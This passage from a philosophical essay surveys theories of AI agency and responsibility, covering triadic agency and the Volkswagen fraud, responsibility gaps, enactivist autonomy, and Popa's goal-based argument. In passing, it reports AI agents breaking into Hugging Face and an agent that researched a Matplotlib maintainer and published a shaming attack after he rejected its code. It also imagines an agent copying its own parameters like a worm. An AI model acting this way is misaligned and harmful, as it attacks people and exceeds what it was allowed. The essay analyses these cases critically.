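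The recommendation depends partly on the empirical question of how language affects people, and it would be stronger with evidence that people blame companies less when they hear the word "agent". Even if the word did have this effect, that would be a reason to use it carefully, not a reason to think that computers aren't agents.

The two works are also in some tension. In 2006 Johnson stated as fact that computers can never be moral agents. If people are free to decide what to make of these systems, they could presumably decide to call them moral agents, and it is unclear in what sense they would be wrong. The best way to reconcile the two works is to say that whether a computer has mental states is a matter of fact, but people can choose which facts should determine what counts as an "agent". Tethering is then mainly a recommendation, and one reason for it is that people make and deploy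 computers.

### Dividing up the Volkswagen fraud

Johnson and Verdicchio apply this way of thinking to the Volkswagen emissions case. The cheating software adjusted valves and catalytic converters during official tests, and emissions on the road could reach 40 times the legal limit.

They distinguish two kinds of agency. Anything that helps to bring about an outcome has causal agency, so an alarm clock has it when it wakes someone up. Intentional agency belongs to those whose intentions start the chain of causes. They use the term "triadic agency" for people acting with artifacts. A user delegates a goal to a designer, who creates an artifact to achieve it, and the artifact then helps to cause the outcome. By "user" they mean whoever commissions the artifact. At Volkswagen this was top management, and the triad doesn't include the people who drove the cars.

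Managers set targets for the car's performance and emissions. According to management, the engineers realised that they could not meet the targets without a large investment, were afraid to report this, and added the cheating software on their own. Johnson and Verdicchio think that management still played a part even if this account is true, because managers had set the goals and created a company in which engineers feared the consequences of failure. The table compares this with the imagined case in which an AI replaces the engineers.

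| Role | At Volkswagen | Kind of agency | With an AI as designer | Kind of agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Top management | Intentional and causal | Top management | Intentional and causal |
| Designer | Engineers | Intentional and causal | The AI | Causal only |
| Artifact | Cheating software | Causal only | Cheating software | Causal only |

Their analysis distinguishes kinds of agency, not amounts, so it provides no way to say that the engineers contributed 60 per cent of the fraud and the software 10. All three were necessary and belong to the agency that produced the fraud, but only people can be responsible. Johnson and Verdicchio defend this restriction on practical grounds. They regard responsibility as a way to get people to behave well, so they think it should fall on those who can make bad outcomes less likely. They don't know of anyone who blamed the Volkswagen software.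 This is slight evidence against the fear that people will blame machines, though nobody was calling that software an agent.

When the AI is the designer, investigators have to look at a second triad, the one that produced the AI. Management is again the user, and the designers are the software engineers it hired. Management may have asked for an AI that would solve problems whether or not the solutions were legal. The engineers may have ignored an instruction to keep it within the law, or never asked where the company would use it. Even if an AI chose its own goals and designed its own solutions, Johnson and Verdicchio would trace its behaviour back to the people who had delegated too much to it.

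This procedure always ends with a human being because the investigators keep going until they find one. Johnson and Verdicchio present it as a method for finding people to question, and it is acceptable for that purpose, but it can't also be evidence that AI systems lack intentions. They say computation and intentions are different kinds of thing, but they concede that they have no decisive evidence against computationalism, the view that mental states could be computational.

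### When nobody foresaw the behaviour

Tracing becomes harder when a system's designers and users neither intended nor foresaw what it did. Matthias's "responsibility gap" arises in this situation. If it is unfair to hold programmers responsible for a learning machine's decisions that they can't explain, and the machine can't be responsible either, then nobody is responsible.

Technology and Society's recommendations reply to Matthias that any responsibility gap would arise because people decided to deploy systems without knowing how they would behave, not because the technology is complex. People will still understand in general how such a system works, even when they can't predict or directly control it in a particular situation. They can therefore judge whether it is reliable enough for the job, and they are responsible for that judgement. The recommendations also quote the software agent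 developers Mamdani and Pitt, who want an agent's owner to accept responsibility in advance for everything it might do, without having to approve each action.

This shows that someone can always be made to answer for a system, but not that someone always deserves blame. Suppose a hospital tests its delivery robot for a year and follows every safety standard, and the robot then injures a patient in a way no one could reasonably have expected. The hospital may owe the patient compensation, but it does not follow that anyone there did wrong, and Matthias was worried about what is fair. But blameless accidents also happen with things that do not learn. A carefully made tyre can burst, and we compensate the victims without supposing that the tyre has created a gap in moral responsibility.

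Some victims want punishment as well as compensation. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* reports the philosopher John Danaher's view that robots are not suitable targets for retributive blame, because they lack beliefs, desires and intentions and are not sensitive to moral reasons. If no person is guilty either, nobody can rightly be punished. Tethering can't solve this problem, and may make it worse if people punish whichever person was closest to the machine.

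Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, argues that such gaps are less common than they seem. He grants automated cars and military robots fairly sophisticated forms of agency, which is more than Johnson would allow, but he denies that they act on their own. *Instrumental Robots* sets out his reasoning. A system has "supervised agency" if it pursues a goal based on representations and according to rules, while some authority watches over it and can stop it or take control. Nyholm holds that such a system acts together with its supervisor, and that responsibility falls on the people in this collaboration because they start, supervise and manage what the machine does.

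Nyholm's account shows that one can recognise people's role without denying that machines are agents. However, he and Johnson tie machines to people in different ways. For Johnson, a machine is tied to the people who made it and deployed it for a purpose. Nothing that happens later can undo this history, so her landmine remains tied to them long after everyone has forgotten it. For Nyholm, the tie is present supervision, which can lapse. Nobody is supervising the landmine when the child steps on it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also fit his account badly, since OpenAI had set up the test but was not managing the attack.

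Present supervision is better evidence than a historical tie of who could have prevented a particular harm. The historical tie is more reliable but less informative, because it holds equally for a careful developer and a reckless one. Telling them apart requires finding out what each knew about the system before release and what precautions each took.

### Agency as a social relation

Johnson treats agency as something that human beings have and computers lack. In their 2025 conference paper *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle deny that agency is a property of an individual. They draw on sociology and linguistic anthropology to argue that it is a status people give to one another, and sometimes to things, in social life. On this view, researchers should study when people start to treat an AI system as an agent, and it makes no sense to ask how much agency the system contains.

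Part of their evidence is that people's judgements of agency vary. In a 2024 study they cite, some people who talked to a chatbot regarded it as agent-like and others did not. Languages also differ in how they present agency. Samoan grammar can mark the boy in "the boy threw the rock" differently from the boy in "the boy fell", while English makes it easy to leave out whoever did something.

They use an analysis of agency by Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman, which has two dimensions:

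- flexibility, which covers controlling behaviour, composing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react;
- accountability, which covers being open to praise or blame, having a right to act, and having a duty to act.

Timaite and Castelle apply this to six definitions from the 1990s, including those by Maes, by Russell and Norvig, and by Franklin and Graesser. All six require control and composition. Only the definition by Cristiano Castelfranchi, who researches systems of many interacting agents, includes any part of accountability, namely obligation. This fits the pattern in engineering, where a definition can be useful without specifying who is accountable for the machine.

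They also suspect a motive behind talk of "increasingly agentic" AI. A company that persuades the public that its models are agents may find it easier to avoid blame for what the models do. This incentive is plausible, but it isn't evidence that companies have escaped blame in this way. The criticism also doesn't apply to every measurement of AI systems. Researchers can measure whether a system completes longer tasks unattended without claiming that its agency has increased.

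Variation in people's judgements does not prove that agency is only a social status. People once disagreed about whether whales were fish, and some were wrong. Timaite and Castelle have a better case for accountability, since nobody can be answerable without someone to answer to. Flexibility is harder to treat as a social status, because whether a system can control its behaviour seems to depend on the system. They can reply that control often belongs to a combination, such as a person and a car, but a combination can have abilities whether or not anyone recognises them.

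Their conclusion resembles Johnson's in practice, since they also want to keep developers and companies answerable. But they reject the kind of premise she starts from, that an agent needs intentions of its own. Her view permanently excludes computers from moral agency, while theirs would allow a society to license an AI system as an agent under certain conditions.

The question has become more practical as AI agents have gained access to ordinary channels of communication. An opinion piece in Undark (2026) describes them as public actors that can publish posts, make phone calls, create cryptocurrency wallets, and persuade or pressure people. It discusses OpenClaw, software that gives agents lasting memory and broad permissions. If an agent with such permissions published a false accusation, a tethered description would include the person who gave the agent its task and its account, the company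 that trained the model, and the people who wrote the software connecting the model to the account.

Volkswagen's engineers received their goal from management and then designed something to achieve it, whereas the company that trained the model finished its work before the user had a goal and may never learn what the goal was. The agent chose the means, like the AI in Johnson and Verdicchio's variant, so investigators would have to trace the user's decisions and the developer's separately. The user may have given a careless instruction, and the developer may have known that the model sometimes invents accusations. Triadic agency identifies both as people to question, but it offers no rule for dividing the blame between them.

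## Artificial life: behaving autonomously and making oneself

Johnson and Verdicchio trace a system's behaviour back to people to find out who should answer for it. Some artificial life researchers also look at a system's origins, but to find out whether it produces and maintains itself or depends on something else to do so. A robot that works alone for months may not meet their standard, because its work does not produce the robot itself.

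Froese and colleagues found no agreed definition of autonomy in the field. They also asked whether artificial agents had become more autonomous in the decade or so since the first European artificial life conference. They concluded that the agents had improved in behavioural autonomy, but that the great majority of the research did not address constitutive autonomy. Designers still decided what each agent was and what counted as its success or survival, and the agents got better at meeting those requirements.

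### One definition too easy, the other too hard

Under the behavioural definition of autonomy, a system's identity can have any source. An organism produces its own, but a designer can also impose one, as when an experimenter who breeds robot controllers decides what counts as a single individual. A researcher can therefore apply the same standard to a beetle and a six-legged robot, and compare how well they cross rough ground. Froese and his colleagues argue, however, that this approach has trouble specifying what makes either of them autonomous. They fear that the concept could become meaningless because systems often meet its requirements trivially.

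Constitutive autonomy is defined more precisely, but the definition applies mainly to actual organisms. This is awkward for artificial life researchers, who hope to learn about autonomy by building examples, because almost nothing they have built meets the definition.

The complaint about behavioural autonomy is fair to definitions that require only that nobody intervene, but a behavioural standard can be as demanding as anyone likes. The review mentions, for example, measuring how long a system takes to return to its earlier state after a disturbance. An engineer could push a walking robot, time how long it takes to recover its gait, and set a limit that few robots meet. But no test of this kind can show whether the robot made itself a single thing or its designer did.

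Froese and his co-authors suggest treating the two kinds of autonomy as separate dimensions, so that a system can have a lot of one and none of the other. The behavioural dimension clearly has degrees. Researchers disagree about whether the constitutive dimension does too, and understanding why requires knowing what it means for a system to make itself.

### How a cell makes itself

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term "autopoiesis", from the Greek for self-making, in the 1970s to explain what distinguishes living things. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components, which continuously regenerate the network and make the system a unit distinguishable from its surroundings.

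A cell is the standard example. The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, explains how its parts depend on one another, roughly as follows:

1. Chemical reactions inside the cell turn nutrients into proteins, lipids (fatty molecules) and other large molecules.
2. The lipids assemble into a membrane and the proteins fold into their working shapes, which they can do only if the fluid inside the cell has the right composition.
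3. Some of the folded proteins sit in the membrane and control what enters and leaves, which keeps the fluid's composition right.
4. Other folded proteins, the enzymes, drive the reactions in step 1.

Each part of the system lasts only as long as the others keep working. If the membrane bursts, the contents drift apart and the lipid-producing reactions stop, so nothing repairs the membrane.

The general name for this pattern is organisational closure. Jaeger defines it in terms of constraints, which limit what a process can do. A pipe constrains the water flowing through it, and an enzyme constrains the chemistry of a cell. A system has organisational closure when each of its constraints is a product of at least one other and helps to produce at least one other. Plumbing lacks organisational closure because the water flowing through the pipes doesn't help to produce them.

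A system can have closure in this sense and still exchange matter with its surroundings. A cell constantly takes in food and gets rid of waste, and it would die if it stopped. Closure also takes more than keeping itself going for a while, which a candle flame does by melting the wax that feeds it. Jaeger says that organisms go further by using energy to build constraints that direct the building of more constraints.

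Varela later separated autonomy from autopoiesis, proposing in 1979 that every autonomous system is organisationally closed and that autopoietic systems are one prominent kind. The processes in a closed system must depend on one another and mark the system off as a unit, but they don't have to make molecules. Froese and his colleagues explain that people wanted a definition like this because they also call some systems without a metabolism autonomous, including artificial and social ones.

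### Why robots do not qualify

In 1974 Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe described systems as "by constitution non-autonomous" if their existence as units has nothing to do with their operation. Froese and colleagues say that this applies to all the robots of their time and to most, if not all, artificial agents. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, is still a vacuum cleaner after a year switched off in a cupboard, and when it runs, its cleaning does nothing to make its motor or casing.

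A vacuum cleaner that drives itself back to its charger is a harder case, because it helps to keep itself running. The philosopher Mark Bickhard holds that a system is autonomous to the extent that it actively contributes to its own persistence, so he could allow this robot a small degree of autonomy. Varela would allow it none, because he wrote that a system either is autopoietic or is not, with no intermediate cases. The robot is not autopoietic, since a flat battery stops it but leaves its body intact, and it cannot make itself a new battery.

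Robots fail this test because they don't maintain themselves, not because they have designers. Varela thought that if his account of life was right, people could in principle make living systems "at will", and since the early 1990s chemists have been trying to build simple models of cells in the laboratory. A cell they built would owe its existence to its designers but would have constitutive autonomy if it then maintained itself. Researchers who apply this test can agree with engineers and computer ethicists that software acts with some independence from its designers, but only in the behavioural sense.

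Many artificial life researchers study behaviour and assume that the creature makes itself. Randall Beer, for example, proposes taking an animal's existence for granted and fixing in advance the limits within which it can survive. A programmer might write that a simulated creature dies when its energy reaches zero, and then study how it finds food. The creature is constitutively autonomous "by definition only", as Froese and his co-authors put it, and Beer called the separation of behaviour from self-making somewhat artificial. Starvation in a real animal is a breakdown of the processes that make up the animal, whereas the simulated creature dies because of a rule the programmer wrote.

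### Three conditions for agency

A system that makes itself might still not be an agent. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, reports Ezequiel Di Paolo's argument that an autopoietic system could in principle have no means of responding when its situation gets worse, so it would last only while its surroundings happened to suit it. Di Paolo therefore also requires adaptivity, meaning that the system regulates itself and its interactions with its environment to stay away from the limits beyond which it would fall apart. Virenque and Mossio similarly say that an agent's organisation enables its behaviour, which in turn helps to maintain that organisation.

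Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde give the most detailed version in *Defining Agency* (2009). They start from the ordinary idea that an agent does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in an environment. They derive three conditions from this idea, and hold that each is necessary and that together they are sufficient for minimal agency.

**Individuality** requires a system to define itself as distinct from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a workplace only because somebody finds the grouping useful. Barandiaran and colleagues think people usually call robots agents for similarly weak reasons: the parts are joined together, and the whole does something its designer finds useful. They argue that an agent's identity cannot depend on an observer, because the observer is also an agent and would need another observer, and so on without end.

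This regress shows that some agents must define themselves, but not that all must. If a human observer defines her own identity, the regress stops with her, and the argument doesn't rule out her giving a robot its identity. Their account of norms gives a better reason to require that every agent define itself. A system that has to keep producing itself can fail to do so, and therefore some things are good or bad for it.

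**Interactional asymmetry** requires an agent to be a source of activity, not just something that outside forces push around. Testing whether the system supplies the energy for its movements would miss cases like a bird gliding on the wind, which steers while using very little of its own energy. Statistically measuring how far the system influences what happens would have trouble distinguishing a person who dives off a cliff from one who slips. Only the dive is an action, but gravity and air determine both falls except for a split second at the edge.

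Barandiaran and colleagues therefore ask whether the system can change the conditions under which it interacts with its environment. They write this as

dS/dt = F<sub>Q</sub>(S, E)

dE/dt = G<sub>Q</sub>(S, E)

Δp = H<sub>T</sub>(S)

Here S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other. The equations for S and E have the same form, because how each state changes depends on both. The asymmetry comes from p, which is some of the conditions in Q. During a limited time T, the system changes p and the environment typically does not. The diver uses muscles to go from standing on rock to falling freely. For the bird, p might be the angle of its wings, and small changes in this angle determine where the wind takes it. So the diver and the bird pass, but the person who slips does not.

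They admit that the modeller often decides whether something counts as a condition or an ordinary variable. If the modeller includes the wing angle in the bird's state S, the equation for p is no longer needed and the asymmetry disappears. So the asymmetry requirement partly depends on the description, as Floridi and Sanders's criteria do, although it was meant to identify a fact about the system.

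**Normativity.** The system must regulate its interactions according to its own norms. The tremors of a patient with Parkinson's disease come from her own body and affect her surroundings, for example when she spills her tea. They are not actions, because they are not directed at anything she is trying to do or anything her body needs. A system can fail to meet a norm, unlike a law of nature. For example, a bacterium can fail to find food. That is a failure for the bacterium itself, regardless of what an observer thinks, because it will stop existing if it keeps failing.

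The table gives Barandiaran and colleagues' verdicts on five cases. In passive osmosis, water crosses a cell's membrane without the cell doing anything to cause it.

| Case | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
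| Kitten whose mother warms it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

They also think that the whole agent must do the regulating, not a local part that follows a fixed rule regardless of what the rest is doing. This makes reflexes hard to classify. When someone touches a hot stove, a local circuit pulls her hand away, which is good for her but does not seem to involve her as a whole. They leave this case open.

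### The thermostat, the draughts program and the AI agent

A thermostat fails on individuality because its manufacturer decided which parts belong to it, and it does not produce or repair any of them. It also fails on normativity. A cold room is bad for the people in it but not for the thermostat, which works just as well when set to 12 degrees. Whether it meets the asymmetry condition depends on the description. One could say that it heats the room by switching on the boiler, or that the thermostat and the room are two variables that affect each other.

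A draughts program that learns from its own games owes less of its play to its designer, but on this view that does not make it an agent. Losing is a failure only by the standard the designer chose, and it does not threaten the program's continued existence. Barandiaran and colleagues say that researchers should not treat a system as a model of agency if it only satisfies norms imposed from outside, such as by optimising an externally fixed function. This description covers both the draughts program and the training of neural networks.

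An AI agent comes closer to meeting the asymmetry condition than the others. When it fixes a bug, it can open new files, run tests and write notes that affect the rest of its work. But it consists of parameters, files, computers and the software that connects the parameters to tools, and the people who deploy it decide which of these count as the agent. If it doesn't fix the bug, it has failed by the user's standard, and its parameters are unchanged. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had a great deal of behavioural autonomy, since nobody directed the attack, but the attack did not produce the software or the machines they ran on.

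Performance affects whether an AI agent survives, but only because companies decide to withdraw models that do badly. Farmers also stop planting varieties of wheat that yield too little, but each wheat plant builds its own cells as it grows, so unlike the agent, it has something to maintain whether or not the farmer is satisfied.

### Jaeger's argument that algorithms are tools

Jaeger goes further than saying that present systems fail these tests. He argues that algorithms are tools of real agents and are not agents themselves:

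1. An agent must be able to set goals of its own.
2. Only a system that makes and maintains itself can do this, and its basic goal is to go on existing.
3. An algorithm does not make or maintain itself. People provide its instructions, its objective, its data and the computer it runs on.
4. Therefore an algorithm is not an agent.

He accepts that algorithms have purposes, that some can select among tasks without direct human intervention, and that in machine learning people specify the task only indirectly. He thinks none of this matters, because the objective still comes from outside. He quotes a definition from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on which a software agent acts "on behalf of an individual or an organization", and takes this to mean that the real agent is the person or organisation. That doesn't follow, as Johnson and Powers's example of the stockbroker shows. The argument therefore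 depends on the claim about self-making in step 2.

If that claim is true, making a model larger will not turn it into an agent. Jaeger says that agency depends on a system's organisation, not its size, so his conclusion does not depend on how well AI systems perform. His predictions about what they will be unable to do need separate support, because a system might solve every problem people gave it without producing any part of itself.

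Jaeger distinguishes algorithms from organisms by pointing out that people can store an algorithm, erase it and load it again without affecting its performance, while an organism has to work constantly to stay alive. This contrast is not quite right, because clinics keep human embryos frozen for years, during which they do practically no work, and some of them grow into people after thawing. The important difference is that a thawed embryo goes back to building itself, while a reloaded program goes back to running on a machine that people built and look after.

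It is also unclear how much of itself a system has to make. A patient with a mechanical heart valve depends on a part that her body did not produce and cannot repair, and she is as much an agent as she was before the operation. Jaeger could say that her body still makes nearly everything else. But then there must be a minimum that a system has to make of itself to be an agent, and a definition that requires every constraint to come from within the system doesn't set one.

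Jaeger concedes that programs can imitate self-production. Researchers have known since John von Neumann's work that patterns in a simulated grid can reproduce themselves, and some models of computation have operations that rewrite the program's own rules. But engineers build computers to keep software separate from hardware, so that the same machine can run any program. A cell has no such separation. Genes guide the production of enzymes, and the cell needs enzymes to read and copy its genes. Jaeger says that to match this, an algorithm would have to generate its own hardware according to its own goals. Putting it in a robot would not be enough if engineers supplied the sensors and motors.

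### Agency without life

Jaeger cites Barandiaran and his co-authors to support his account of natural agency, but they do not think an agent has to be alive. They define an autonomous system as a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would tend to run down without the others. An agent is such a system that also adjusts its interaction with the environment in ways that help to maintain some of these processes. The processes may be chemical reactions, but also patterns of brain activity, social habits or sensorimotor loops, in which a creature's movements change what it senses and what it senses guides its next movements.

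Suppose a woman runs every morning before work. Running makes her tired enough to go to bed early, going to bed early makes her wake early, and waking early gives her time to run. If she stops one of these for a few months, the others will probably lapse too. The routine keeps itself going somewhat as a cell does, and some things are good or bad for it. A late party is bad for the routine even if it doesn't harm her health.

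This helps explain actions that threaten a person's survival. If all goals ultimately come from the need to stay alive, a hunger strike is hard to explain. Jaeger treats human suicide as a peculiar exception in which people overcome their survival instinct. Barandiaran and colleagues can say that a hunger striker is preserving something else that she must sustain through action, such as a political commitment around which she has organised her life. On this view, what her body needs conflicts with what her commitment requires, and she acts on the commitment.

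Enactivism is the view that a mind arises from an organism's activity in its environment. In *Autonomy and Enactivism* (2017), Barandiaran complains that people have too often equated autonomy with autopoiesis. He argues that enactivists who explain the mind through sensing and moving still need a theory of autonomy, because it explains where norms come from and what makes a cognitive subject a single thing.

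A robot might have this kind of autonomy without making its own body. Suppose its controller strengthens any connection it uses and lets unused ones fade. A pattern of movement would then survive only if the robot kept repeating it. If several patterns came to support one another, and together steered the robot into situations where they would recur, the network of patterns would have to maintain itself. The designer would have supplied the body and the rule for strengthening connections, but not the network of patterns.

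The runner's routine uses muscles and a brain that her metabolism maintains, so the example does not show that habits could sustain an agent that is not alive. In 2009 Barandiaran and colleagues themselves described autonomy in behaviour and brain activity as an "almost unexplored avenue of research". Their proposal shows that the definition allows for lifeless agents, but not that any exist.

Language models don't fit the proposal well, because their parameters typically stay fixed during use and do not fade when nobody uses them. An AI agent's notes could in principle fit better. Suppose its software deletes every note that the agent has not rewritten within a week, and two of the notes each contain an instruction to rewrite the other. The two notes would survive only if the agent kept rewriting them. If the agent also began to steer its conversations with users so that it always had time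 to do this, the system would seem to meet the definition. This could mean that agency is easier to produce in software than Jaeger thinks, or that the definition is too weak, which seems more plausible if one doubts that two notes can have interests.

Tomczyk argues that a group of people, or a person combined with a machine, is not a living thing but can meet all three conditions because its living members are autopoietic. A programmer and an AI agent working together might then form an agent, even if the software would not be one by itself. Tomczyk says that designers always set the boundaries of artificial systems, and she leaves wholly artificial agents for separate treatment. But she suggests that if anyone ever creates an artificial autonomous system, it will function just like a living organism without being biologically alive.

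### Whether a computation can sustain itself

Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands, in *Strange (mental) machines* (2025), argue that autonomy and computation are compatible in principle, though enactivists have often treated them as opposites. An organism can stay alive only if it responds to its circumstances fairly consistently, and this requires mechanisms. Any consistent mechanism, they say, can be described as a computation, meaning a series of steps that someone could carry out without insight or judgement. It should therefore be possible to describe the processes that keep an autonomous system going in this way too.

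They do not mean that a cell is a computer running a program. Their example is the Watt governor, a mechanical device that regulates a steam engine. It performs no calculations, but one can describe its operation mathematically as a sequence of steps. An organism likewise does not follow a list of instructions, because its structure determines how it responds.

They also question the enactivist account of norms. If an organism has to evaluate its situation, and the evaluation is itself a change in the organism's structure, it is unclear what evaluates that change. If blind mechanisms can do the evaluating, it is unclear why anyone should add that the situation has a meaning for the organism. Barandiaran and colleagues partly answer this. On their account, a norm exists whenever a system needs certain conditions to continue, so a bacterium does not have to judge that sugar is good for it.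 But this notion of a norm is rather thin, and it will not satisfy someone who expects an agent to care about its goals.

Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues use the term "proto-cognitive" for intelligent behaviour in systems that are organisationally closed but neither alive nor conscious. They think such behaviour came before life and made it possible. Their examples include certain inorganic chemical objects and patterns in the Game of Life, a simulation in which each square of a grid is on or off. A square that is off comes on at the next step if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, and one that is already on stays on if two or three are. One pattern of five squares, the glider, reappears every four steps, one square further along a diagonal. The squares that are on at each step bring about those at the next, and a collision can destroy the pattern permanently.

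Whether a glider sustains itself depends on whether a simulated thing can sustain itself at all. Froese and colleagues note that some researchers require an autonomous system to be physical or chemical, while others allow a simulated entity to be autonomous within its computational world. One objection is that the glider does nothing to maintain the computer it depends on, but the same is true of a plant and the Sun. A stronger objection is that the computer does all the work of turning squares on and off, whereas a plant's own parts produce its other parts.

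Running a computational description of a process also does not necessarily reproduce the process. A computer can run an accurate model of digestion without digesting anything. So Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues have a good reply to the claim that closure is in principle beyond computation, but not to Jaeger's claim that existing software does not make itself.

Jaeger also makes the stronger claim that any algorithmic simulation of an organism must remain incomplete, citing mathematical arguments that he credits to Robert Rosen and others. Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues do not think that mathematics alone can establish or rule out non-computational processes in organisms. They allow that such processes might have a small but decisive influence. However, they add that nobody has yet shown that undecidability, the existence of problems that no algorithm can solve, occurs anywhere in the physical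 world.

Current AI agents would not qualify as making themselves even if gliders did. A glider regenerates its own pattern, but a language model uses its parameters to answer a question without producing them. An AI agent with access to its parameter file might copy it to another machine, as a computer worm copies itself, but the agent would be reproducing something that training had already made, and somebody would still have to keep the second machine running.

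## Whether a designed system can have goals of its own

Unlike Jaeger, Popa does not require an agent to make itself, and she ascribes minimal agency to some AI systems. But she thinks the goals these systems pursue belong to people, and this is her main reason for holding people responsible for what the systems do.

### Popa's argument

The argument that Popa gave in 2021 goes roughly as follows:

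1. The kind of autonomy that matters to agency involves pursuing goals. Running without human intervention is not enough.
2. An artificial system's goals come from the people who designed it. If it sets goals for itself, these are sub-goals that help to achieve the designers' goals in particular circumstances.
3. Therefore any agency the system has depends on human goals.
4. Responsibility belongs to those who set the goals.
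5. Therefore people, not the system, are responsible for what it does.

Popa's main example is a program that monitors a patient's mental health. It uses machine learning to recognise warning signs in what the patient tells it, including signs nobody listed in advance, and may then suggest a helpline. The suggestion serves the goal of getting the patient to seek help, which serves the further goal of improving the patient's well-being. A chatbot that matches certain inputs to a few stock replies also runs without intervention, but it doesn't adjust to the patient in this way, so Popa thinks the question of agency arises only for the monitoring program.

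Suppose the patient writes something ambiguous, and the program overestimates the risk that she will harm herself. Popa says that the workings of the software alone cannot explain this, and that the error makes sense because the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help and preferred false alarms to missed ones. This explanation is good if the designers did choose caution. But the program might overestimate risk only because its training data contained too many people in crisis, in which case no goal explains the error.

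Now suppose the program concludes too early that the patient has recovered, stops recommending anything, and she falls ill again. Someone who believes in a responsibility gap might say that nobody could have foreseen what the program would infer. Popa replies that the program failed at the task it was built for, so investigators should look at how its developers designed and trained it. They may also question the doctors who judged it suitable for this patient. They can do this without understanding each of the program's internal operations, as long as its developers are open about its goals. Popa expects regulators to deal with developers who state one goal and pursue another.

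A system can also achieve its goal and still do harm. Popa discusses a toy robot that learns to entertain a child by running around the flat, and then collides with the child and injures him. She therefore asks both whether a system did what its designers wanted and whether it violated other norms, such as safety.

Step 4 is doubtful as it stands, since Johnson and Powers's stockbroker is responsible for reckless trades even though her goals are her client's. Popa could reply that the broker adopted those goals for her own reasons and could give them up, whereas the program cannot. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on whether the program could have any goals of its own, and therefore on step 2.

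Other writers draw a similar line between given and self-given purposes. Noller (2024), in *Extended human agency*, calls intelligence "heteronomous" if it realises a purpose from something else and "autonomous" if it realises a purpose it gave itself. Riegler, in *The paradox of autonomy*, uses the term "subgoal-autonomy" for machines that can only look for the best series of sub-goals to meet a purpose someone else defined. He contrasts it with "emergent" autonomy, in which a system has purposes of its own. The designer of a robotic lawnmower cares about its output, short grass, whereas an animal acts to control its input, as when it drinks to stop feeling thirsty.

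Unlike Popa, Riegler expects machines with emergent autonomy to exist eventually. He thinks this will create a paradox, because engineers give service robots more autonomy to help them cope with unpredictable people, but a robot with goals completely independent of ours would no longer take instructions.

Sub-goals can already cause trouble. Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* (2026) describes an AI agent that submitted code to Matplotlib, a programming library. When Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code, the agent researched him and published an attack on its blog that portrayed his decision as prejudiced, in an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. Popa could call the attack a sub-goal of getting the code accepted. This seems right, but we can infer little from it about whether the person who ran the agent wanted the attack, because an agent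 can pursue a sub-goal that serves someone's purpose while doing something that person would have forbidden.

### What a trait is for

Popa (2020), in *Artificial Life and ‘Nature’s Purposes’*, uses a theory of biological functions to argue that artificial systems and organisms differ in whose goals they pursue. The claim needs an argument because organisms did not set their own goals either, and one might think that evolution gave animals theirs much as engineers give robots theirs.

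Some harmless butterflies have the colours of species that birds avoid. Saying that a butterfly has this pattern in order to avoid birds seems to explain the pattern by something that happens only later, when birds leave the butterfly alone. According to the selected-effect theory, the explanation refers to the butterfly's ancestors. Those with the pattern survived more often and left more offspring, which is why this butterfly has it now. On this theory, a trait's function is whatever past selection kept it for, so there can be purposes in nature that nobody intended.

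Popa then argues:

1. If the autonomy of artificial life forms differed from that of organisms only in degree, the same type of explanation should work for the behaviour of both.
2. The evolutionary history of organisms can explain what their behaviour is for, but artificial life forms have no such history.
3. Therefore the difference is not only one of degree.

She directs this at artificial life researchers who hope to understand natural autonomy by building autonomous creatures. She says that if people supplied the creatures' goals, researchers may find in them only the agency that humans projected.

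Her case study is the xenobot, a small assembly of living cells that Sam Kriegman and his colleagues described in 2020. An evolutionary algorithm designed the assemblies in a computer simulation. It generated many candidates, scored them on a task such as moving about, pushing objects or carrying them, and made altered copies of the best ones for the next round. The researchers then built chosen designs by hand from the embryonic cells of the frog *Xenopus laevis*.

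A xenobot can do its task without help from the experimenters, and it is made of cells with an evolutionary history. Popa points out that the cells evolved to do other things, as parts of a frog. The purpose of the xenobot as a whole depends on the "desired behaviour" that the researchers put into the simulation. That behaviour reflects broader human interests, since Kriegman and his colleagues hoped that such machines might deliver drugs inside the body or help clean up the environment.

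But an evolutionary algorithm also selects among designs. If one design replaced its rivals because it moved further, movement would seem to be its selected effect. Popa answers that the design survived because it met a criterion set by the programmer, not because it belonged to a type that persisted through the effects of a trait. At most, she says, the algorithm simulates natural selection. She mentions Karl Sims, who bred computer images in 1991 by having a person pick the most attractive ones to produce the next generation.

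This answer contrasts two things that can both be true. The design met the programmer's criterion because it moved well, so it persisted through an effect of its shape. A butterfly's pattern also has to meet a criterion of sorts, which depends on what birds refuse to eat. The difference is that only the programmer's criterion was intended. Popa can rely on that difference, but then the selected-effect theory isn't what separates xenobots from organisms.

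Popa doubts that artificial organisms would acquire functions of their own if they could reproduce, because breeding them might be equivalent to selectively breeding animals. (In 2021 Kriegman and his colleagues reported that xenobots could gather loose cells into clumps that became new xenobots.)

### Animals bred for human purposes

The comparison with breeding raises a problem, because domesticated animals were also selected for human ends, and no one denies that their organs have biological functions. As Popa reports, the philosopher Elselijn Kingma uses the example of dairy cows. Farmers kept cows that gave more milk than their calves needed, so those cows survived and reproduced. On the selected-effect theory, giving this extra milk is therefore a function like any other. Kingma adds that cows also put pressure on humans to digest milk as adults, so one might say that the cows domesticated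 us.

Popa replies that breeders modified or took over traits that natural selection had already shaped, so supplying people with milk is not the proper function of these traits. She also rejects the reversed story, in which cows shaped people to digest milk, because cows never intended this, whereas people intended to breed cows that gave more milk.

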